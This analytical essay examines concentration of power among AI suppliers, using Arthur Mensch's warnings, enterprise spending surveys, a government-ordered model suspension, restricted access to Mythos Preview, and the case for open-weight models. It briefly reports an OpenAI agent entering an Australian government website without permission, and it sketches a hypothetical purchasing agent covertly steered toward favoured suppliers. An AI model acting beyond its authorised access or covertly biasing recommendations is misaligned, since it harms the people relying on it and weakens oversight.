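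The best evidence would be several years of software and AI bills from a large sample of companies. BCG's survey of 434 IT buyers comes closer to this than AI companies' revenue does, but it dates from July 2025 and measures planned spending. For each category, BCG subtracted the share of buyers who planned to cut spending from the share who planned to increase it. The result was +45 percentage points for AI, +5 for central business systems, +4 for CRM and −10 for communication and collaboration software.

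BCG claimed in this chart's heading that spending was shifting away from SaaS. That fits collaboration software, but more buyers planned to raise their CRM spending than to cut it. 80% of buyers also expected their total IT budget to grow in 2026, so many could pay for AI without cancelling anything.

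## The warning about three or four companies

In his summit speech of 19 February 2026, Mensch raised the question of how many suppliers share the money spent on AI, which spending figures don't show. If AI replaces more than half of enterprise software and only a handful of companies control AI, those companies could gain power over much of the work that businesses do.

### The speech

"We are facing too much concentration of power in artificial intelligence," Mensch told the delegates, according to European Business Magazine's *What Happened at the AI Summit in Delhi?*. He did not want "three or four enormous companies" to own "the deployment and the making of AI" or "access to information". The magazine lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as the dominant American developers, but Mensch names no company in the passages it quotes.

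Making AI means training models, and deploying it means running them for users, which a company can do with a model that somebody else trained. When the bottling plant sends a purchase request to a model in an American data centre, it may depend on one company for the model and on another for the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are building most of those data centres, and Google also has a strong position in training models.

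Reports differ on the third thing the companies might own. IANS's *Global CEOs emphasise autonomy, mass empowerment in AI ecosystem* (2026) gives it as "access to intelligence", while the magazine gives it as "access to information". A voter who gets her news from a chatbot has reason to worry about who controls access to information, whereas the bottling plant needs access to intelligence, meaning a model that can read its invoices.

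Mensch wanted countries and institutions to run open-source models themselves. He said everyone who runs AI should have access to "the on and off button". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that he also called on governments to invest in AI infrastructure and use local and regional providers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *AI To Profoundly Transform Global Economy, World Equilibrium in Coming Years*, he said the world had to "ban excessive leverage", but he doesn't say in the published extracts how much leverage is excessive or who would enforce the ban.

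Few people at the summit publicly disagreed with Mensch. MIT Sloan ME's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also warned against centralising AI and called its democratisation "the only fair and safe path forward". Mozilla's *Behind the Velvet Rope* (2026) describes near-universal agreement that a few dominant companies must not control AI, but no agreement on what "sovereignty" means. Altman can support democratisation in the sense of giving everybody access to ChatGPT while OpenAI keeps the power to turn it off, but Mensch's proposal would take that power away from OpenAI.

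### "Distraction tactics"

On 20 February, Le Monde and the radio station France Inter asked Mensch about the extreme risks that American AI executives had been describing. In January, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of advanced AI systems and of people using them to make biological weapons. At the summit, Altman had suggested an international body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

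"These are mostly distraction tactics," Mensch replied, according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. He called the extreme risks "still science fiction" and said the real danger in the near future was massive influence on how people think and vote. He added that the same people who were talking about extreme risks owned the tools for that influence.

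This argument is about motives and doesn't show whether a model can help make a biological weapon. Amodei could be right about that even if the subject also suited Anthropic. The two dangers may also make each other worse, because who controls a model would matter more if it could help its user design a pathogen.

Mensch's later remarks were less dismissive. In May he told French deputies that modern models could orchestrate cyberattacks and suggest ways to exploit weaknesses. By September he was accusing competitors of handling dangerous systems carelessly. In *'A cover for the negligence'*, Constantin (2026) reports that Mensch used the title phrase to describe the American safety debate and warned that agents with many tools "can go and do things that you do not expect". Earlier that month, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website without permission. Mensch said that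 Mistral gives customers systems for monitoring their agents, and the company had no plans to slow its own development.

### Price and withdrawal

In his essay of 15 October, "Build or surrender", Mensch argued that whoever owns a closed AI model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available, as summarised in *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A closed model is available only through its supplier or a licensed host.

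Price matters less than he implies for an application like the plant's. At Mistral's prices, the model that reads its purchase requests costs €260 a year. If the price rose tenfold, the plant would pay €2,600, still under 2% of what it used to pay for seats. Price matters more for coding agents, which Mensch himself estimates at €30 a day per engineer. At that rate, a company with 200 engineers would pay €1.3 million a year, and twice that if the price doubled.

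Silicon Continent's *Three theses on AI value capture* argues that open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run, limit what the leading AI companies can charge. It compares Claude Opus 4.6, at $25 per million tokens of output, with the Chinese open-weight model MiniMax M2.5, at $1.15. But the limit must be fairly high, since many customers were willing to pay about 22 times as much for Claude.

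Losing access to a model is the greater danger for the plant. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic suspended its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an order from the US government. Air Street Press' *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty* says the order covered every foreign national. VUB, a university in Brussels, gives a slightly different account, saying that Washington wanted Fable 5 available only to American citizens and that Anthropic then took it offline for all customers. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* (2026). About 490 of the plant's purchase requests would have arrived in that time.

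The French AI and Digital Council said the suspension had made real the "kill switch" threat that people had often raised in the months before. It also showed that a government can control the switch. Splitting Anthropic into ten American companies would not have helped European customers, because Washington could have given all ten the same order.

The practical damage was probably small, because Anthropic had announced the two models only on 9 June and hardly anyone could have built an important process around them. A suspension after two years of daily use would be far more disruptive. Ordinary software carries this risk too. In 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela following an American executive order.

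### Mythos Preview

A supplier can also decide who gets a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. It wanted them to use the model to secure their software.

Suppose a bank's payment system has an unnoticed flaw. If everyone gets the model on the same day, an attacker may find the flaw before the bank's engineers can repair it. Getting the model three months early would give the bank a head start. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, concluded in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* that the model was much better at exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had a genuine security reason, even if some people exaggerated the danger.

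The choice still affected everyone left out. If Anthropic gives the model to one bank but not its competitor, the competitor has to wait, and its customers and government have no say in the decision. In May the EU was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic for early access to their best cybersecurity models, according to The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military*.

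Mensch told the deputies that Mythos should not scan the French army's code because this would create a dependence that was almost impossible to reverse. He also claimed that Mistral's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same weaknesses. These two statements are hard to reconcile. If other models can find the same weaknesses, the army could switch to them, and Anthropic gained little power by restricting Mythos. If they can't, the army would give up some security by refusing Mythos.

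### Data, competition and influence

In a LinkedIn post in July 2026, Mensch told companies that suppliers of closed models were forcing customers to let them keep data, which gave the suppliers "immense leverage". As customers connect a model to more of their internal systems, the supplier can see how those customers work. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Mensch says proprietary AI models give labs a front-row seat* quotes his claim that some AI laboratories had "a track record of going after their most successful customers thanks to this information".

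The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’* checked these claims. A US court did order OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT records during a copyright case, but the order excluded business customers and the court later lifted it. Mensch gave no evidence that suppliers use customers' information to decide which customers to compete with.

Suppliers do compete with their customers, though. In 2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf from its models while developing Claude Code, a rival product. Anthropic could have inferred that coding was a good business from the number of tokens Windsurf bought, without knowing any of Windsurf's secrets. In November 2026, Anthropic launched applications that compete with Google's and Microsoft's, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

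This puts software vendors in a more awkward position than their customers. Anthropic isn't going to compete with the bottling plant, but it sells Cowork to the same kind of customer as ServiceNow, whose tool for building agents uses Claude by default. Vendors of rented software can also see into their customers' businesses, as Salesforce's control of customer records shows, so a company that replaces a vendor with a closed model may only be changing who can see into its business.

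On 20 February, Mensch stressed the danger of influence on opinion, which mostly concerns public assistants. He called ChatGPT and Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, potential "thought control instruments" and feared an "information oligopoly". An AI purchasing agent could also influence decisions. Suppose the plant's agent recommends a supplier for each of 10,000 purchases worth €5 million in total. If somebody steered 2% of that money towards favoured suppliers, those suppliers would gain €100,000 in sales, nearly 400 times what the plant pays for the model. Mensch did not claim that any company had done this. Such steering would be hard to detect, because the plant would have to compare the agent's recommendations with those of another model.

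### How many companies share the market

Several surveys measure which suppliers' models companies use, but most come from firms with an interest in the answer. Menlo Ventures (2025), a venture-capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, put Anthropic first in mid-2025. a16z, which has invested in both OpenAI and Mistral, put OpenAI first half a year later. Its survey covered 100 heads of IT at very large companies, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality*.

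The most recent figures in the table come from Ramp, which sells company cards and expense software and can see its customers' payments. Ramp has less reason to favour one AI company, though it uses the data to promote its business. Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026) reports Ramp's figures for May 2026.

| Source | Period | Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
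|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Mid-2025 | Use of models in working products | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| a16z | Late 2025 | Spending on models | About 56% | Not given | Not given |
| a16z | Forecast for 2026 | Spending on models | 53% | 18% | 18% |
| Ramp | May 2026 | American businesses that pay through Ramp | 39% | 41% | Not given |

Each investor's survey ranks one of the investor's portfolio companies first. This isn't necessarily bias, because Menlo Ventures measured use and a16z measured spending. If a business sends most of its simple requests to a cheap model and a few difficult ones to an expensive model, the cheap model will lead in use and the expensive one in spending.

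The surveys differ less on concentration. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together had 77% of use in Menlo's figures, and the IT heads in a16z's survey expected them to have 89% of spending in 2026. Meta's Llama had another 9% of use in mid-2025 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek 1%, leaving 13% for everyone else, including Mistral. So "three or four companies" already described the market for models fairly well when Mensch gave his speech.

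Many customers use more than one of them. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that Ramp counts a business as an AI user if it pays for any AI in a month, and that 55.9% did so in September. Begeek calls the 41% and 39% figures market shares, but they add up to 80%, so if they are shares of all the businesses in Ramp's sample, at least 24% of those businesses must have paid both suppliers. Begeek also reports that companies readily change suppliers when a better or cheaper model comes out, and by August OpenAI was catching up with Anthropic.

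The market has grown so fast that old market-share figures may be of little use. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), its latest annual report on enterprise AI, puts companies' spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the whole market a year earlier.

### Chinese models in American companies

Spending figures also miss much of the use of open-weight models. A company that downloads the Chinese model Qwen and runs it on rented machines pays a cloud provider but may pay Qwen's developer nothing. Ramp can see the cloud bill but not which model the company is running.

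American companies have begun to do this on a noticeable scale. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives reported that both start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, the code editor Sanofi uses. The Record described the findings in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs' concern is security rather than competition, and they want to bar these models from federal contract work.

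If well-known American companies can run part of their business on free Chinese models, the leading suppliers Mensch warned about have less power over those companies than their market shares suggest. But the chairs also warned in their report that removing the models later would take years. If that is right, customers can become dependent on an open-weight model too, even though its developer can't switch it off.

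### Sixty applications and one model

The forecast and the warning can conflict. Suppose the bottling company replaces 60 small rented products, each from a different vendor, with 60 applications that all call the same model. Each old vendor had a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, and so does the new model supplier. On average, the company loses the use of 0.6 applications a year either way. But the old failures came one at a time, and staff could use a spreadsheet for a week. Now all 60 applications stop together, perhaps once in a century, and there aren't enough people to do all the work by hand.

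The company's accounts would hardly show this dependence. If each application costs as much to run as the purchasing program, the model supplier would receive €15,600 a year, whereas the 60 vendors used to receive about €200,000. Measuring concentration by spending would therefore miss most of the dependence.

How much a company depends on an AI provider varies with the kind of application. Greenleaf used AI to write its CRM program, but the finished program can show a list of contacts without calling a model. If Anthropic withdrew Claude Code, Greenleaf could still look up its tenants and use another company's coding agent to make changes. The plant's program calls a model to turn "the pump on line 3 is leaking" into a part number, and if the model became unavailable, the technician could type the number herself. An agent that handles the whole request has no such fallback unless somebody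 builds one.

So custom applications, the case Mensch described to CNBC, need not increase concentration much, but agents that run on a closed model could increase it a lot. Customers who get agents from their current software vendor may not know which model they depend on, but the vendor can test a replacement once for thousands of customers.

### Changing the model

The danger is much smaller if a company can replace one model with another. The technical part is often simple, since the developer sends the same request to a different supplier. Switching is difficult because two equally good models make different mistakes.

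Suppose the old and the new model each handle 98% of the plant's 10,000 yearly purchase requests correctly, so each gets 200 wrong. If they fail on different requests, the outcome changes for 400 of them. The plant can find those 400 by running last year's requests through the new model, which costs about €260. Somebody then has to review them, which takes 33 hours at five minutes each. That is about a week's work for one application. For 60 applications it is about 2,000 hours, more than most people work in a year.

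A company can reduce this work by keeping its test cases up to date and constantly running a second model on a small share of requests. It also helps to keep the systems of record that Mensch exempts from his forecast, because a company that has its records of suppliers, budgets and past orders in its own database doesn't have to move them when it changes models. A company that lets the model supplier's agent store its instructions and past conversations will find it harder to leave that supplier.

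Ramp's customers probably find it easier to change suppliers than this company would. Many businesses mainly pay for assistants such as ChatGPT or Claude, and an employee can learn to use a different assistant in an afternoon.

### Open weights as a remedy

In July, Mensch urged companies to go beyond keeping a second model ready by using open-weight models, storing their data in open systems and setting strict rules for what AI may access. He also told them to train their models continually on records of their own work. He admitted that this meant moving all their IT to new platforms. Mistral sells the products for these changes.

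An open-weight model removes several of the ways an AI company could gain power over its customers. If the plant has a copy of the weights on its own machine, nobody else can switch the model off, retire the version the plant has tested or watch what the plant asks it. The supplier also can't raise the price of that copy. Open weights do little to limit a developer's influence, because the developer could train a bias into the model before releasing it. But outsiders are more likely to find a bias in a model they can examine freely.

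They may also perform better on specialised work. The hedge fund Bridgewater and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen further on Bridgewater's assessments of financial documents. Their version was 84.7% accurate, compared with 78.2% for the best leading model, and cost nearly 14 times less to run. Both companies had a stake in this result, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI or Anthropic could buy similar data and probably regain the lead.

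Owning a server is expensive for a small user. If a server that can run a large model costs €300,000 and lasts five years, it costs €60,000 a year before electricity. The plant would need about 230 applications, at €260 each, to spend that much on a supplier's model. It would do better to share machines through a local hosting company, and could take its copy of the weights to another if the first treated it badly.

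Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, accepts that open models are useful to a company that wants to keep data on its own premises, but she calls the broader reassurance offered by open-source AI "vibes-based". Whittaker (2026) argues in *Open Source* that even open-source AI requires huge amounts of data, labour and infrastructure, and that it does not affect the big companies' distribution networks, economies of scale or power to set standards.

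I find no contradiction between most of what she and Mensch say, because they are talking about different stages.

A copy of the weights protects the plant's purchasing program today, but it doesn't give the plant, or France, the means to train next year's model. Someone with a great many chips has to train that model and then choose to release it. Huxiu makes a similar point about Europe, saying that other people decide an open model's versions, abilities and licence terms, and that the best open models available there increasingly come from China.

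Releasing weights also has a drawback that Mensch says little about. CFG, a European think tank, points out that nobody can recall a model after its release, that users can easily remove its safety restrictions, and that thousands of versions modified in this way are already in circulation. The plant is safe from an off switch because its model can't be recalled. If Anthropic had released the weights of Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had the same permanent access as the banks.

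Mistral now largely lets customers decide how to use its models. "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business," Mensch said of defence customers in AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used by defence* (2026). This fits his objection to suppliers that dictate permitted uses, but it leaves all the responsibility with the customer.

### Europe's choice and Mistral's suppliers

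European politicians disagree about how much of this Europe should pay for. European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen argues that Europe can gain a lot from AI without building the most advanced models. Mensch replied in October that Europe would then get "leftovers", and noted that Europe already pays American cloud and software providers more than €260 billion a year. Jarek Kutylowski, who runs the German translation company DeepL, agrees with Mensch. He argues that software companies now spend part of their budgets on models instead of engineers' salaries, and that without European models this money goes to the US.

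Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, criticises a different proposal, to offer American companies energy and quick building permits in exchange for access to their models. She objects to Europe giving up almost anything to get the latest models. The bottling plant example partly supports her, since the plant doesn't need the best model in the world to read invoices, but a bank looking for flaws in its payment system may need it.

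Mistral can't free Europe from American suppliers by itself. It trains and runs its models on chips from Nvidia, an American company and Mistral shareholder. The Decoder puts American investors' total stake at about 30%. Mistral has also sold models through American clouds. Fortune (2025) reports that its 2024 partnership with Microsoft drew criticism because Mistral released several closed models and offered them on Microsoft's cloud service.

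Losing access to chips would do harm more slowly than losing access to a closed model. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling to Mistral, Mistral's existing machines would keep running, and the plant's purchase requests would still go through the next morning. But Mistral would have to abandon its plan to increase its computing capacity sixfold within a year, and it would fall further behind.

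Mistral stands to gain from the remedy as well as the forecast. A company that accepts both will want to replace its rented software and look for a supplier that isn't American or Chinese, and very few such suppliers offer large models. Saillofest (2026), in *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial*, reports that Mistral Large 4 made France third in the world for the strength of its models, behind the US and China.

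But open weights don't guarantee that customers will choose Mistral. Huxiu reports that one Mistral customer recently replaced Mistral's models with three Chinese open-weight models, Qwen, GLM and Kimi, running on European servers, and halved its costs.
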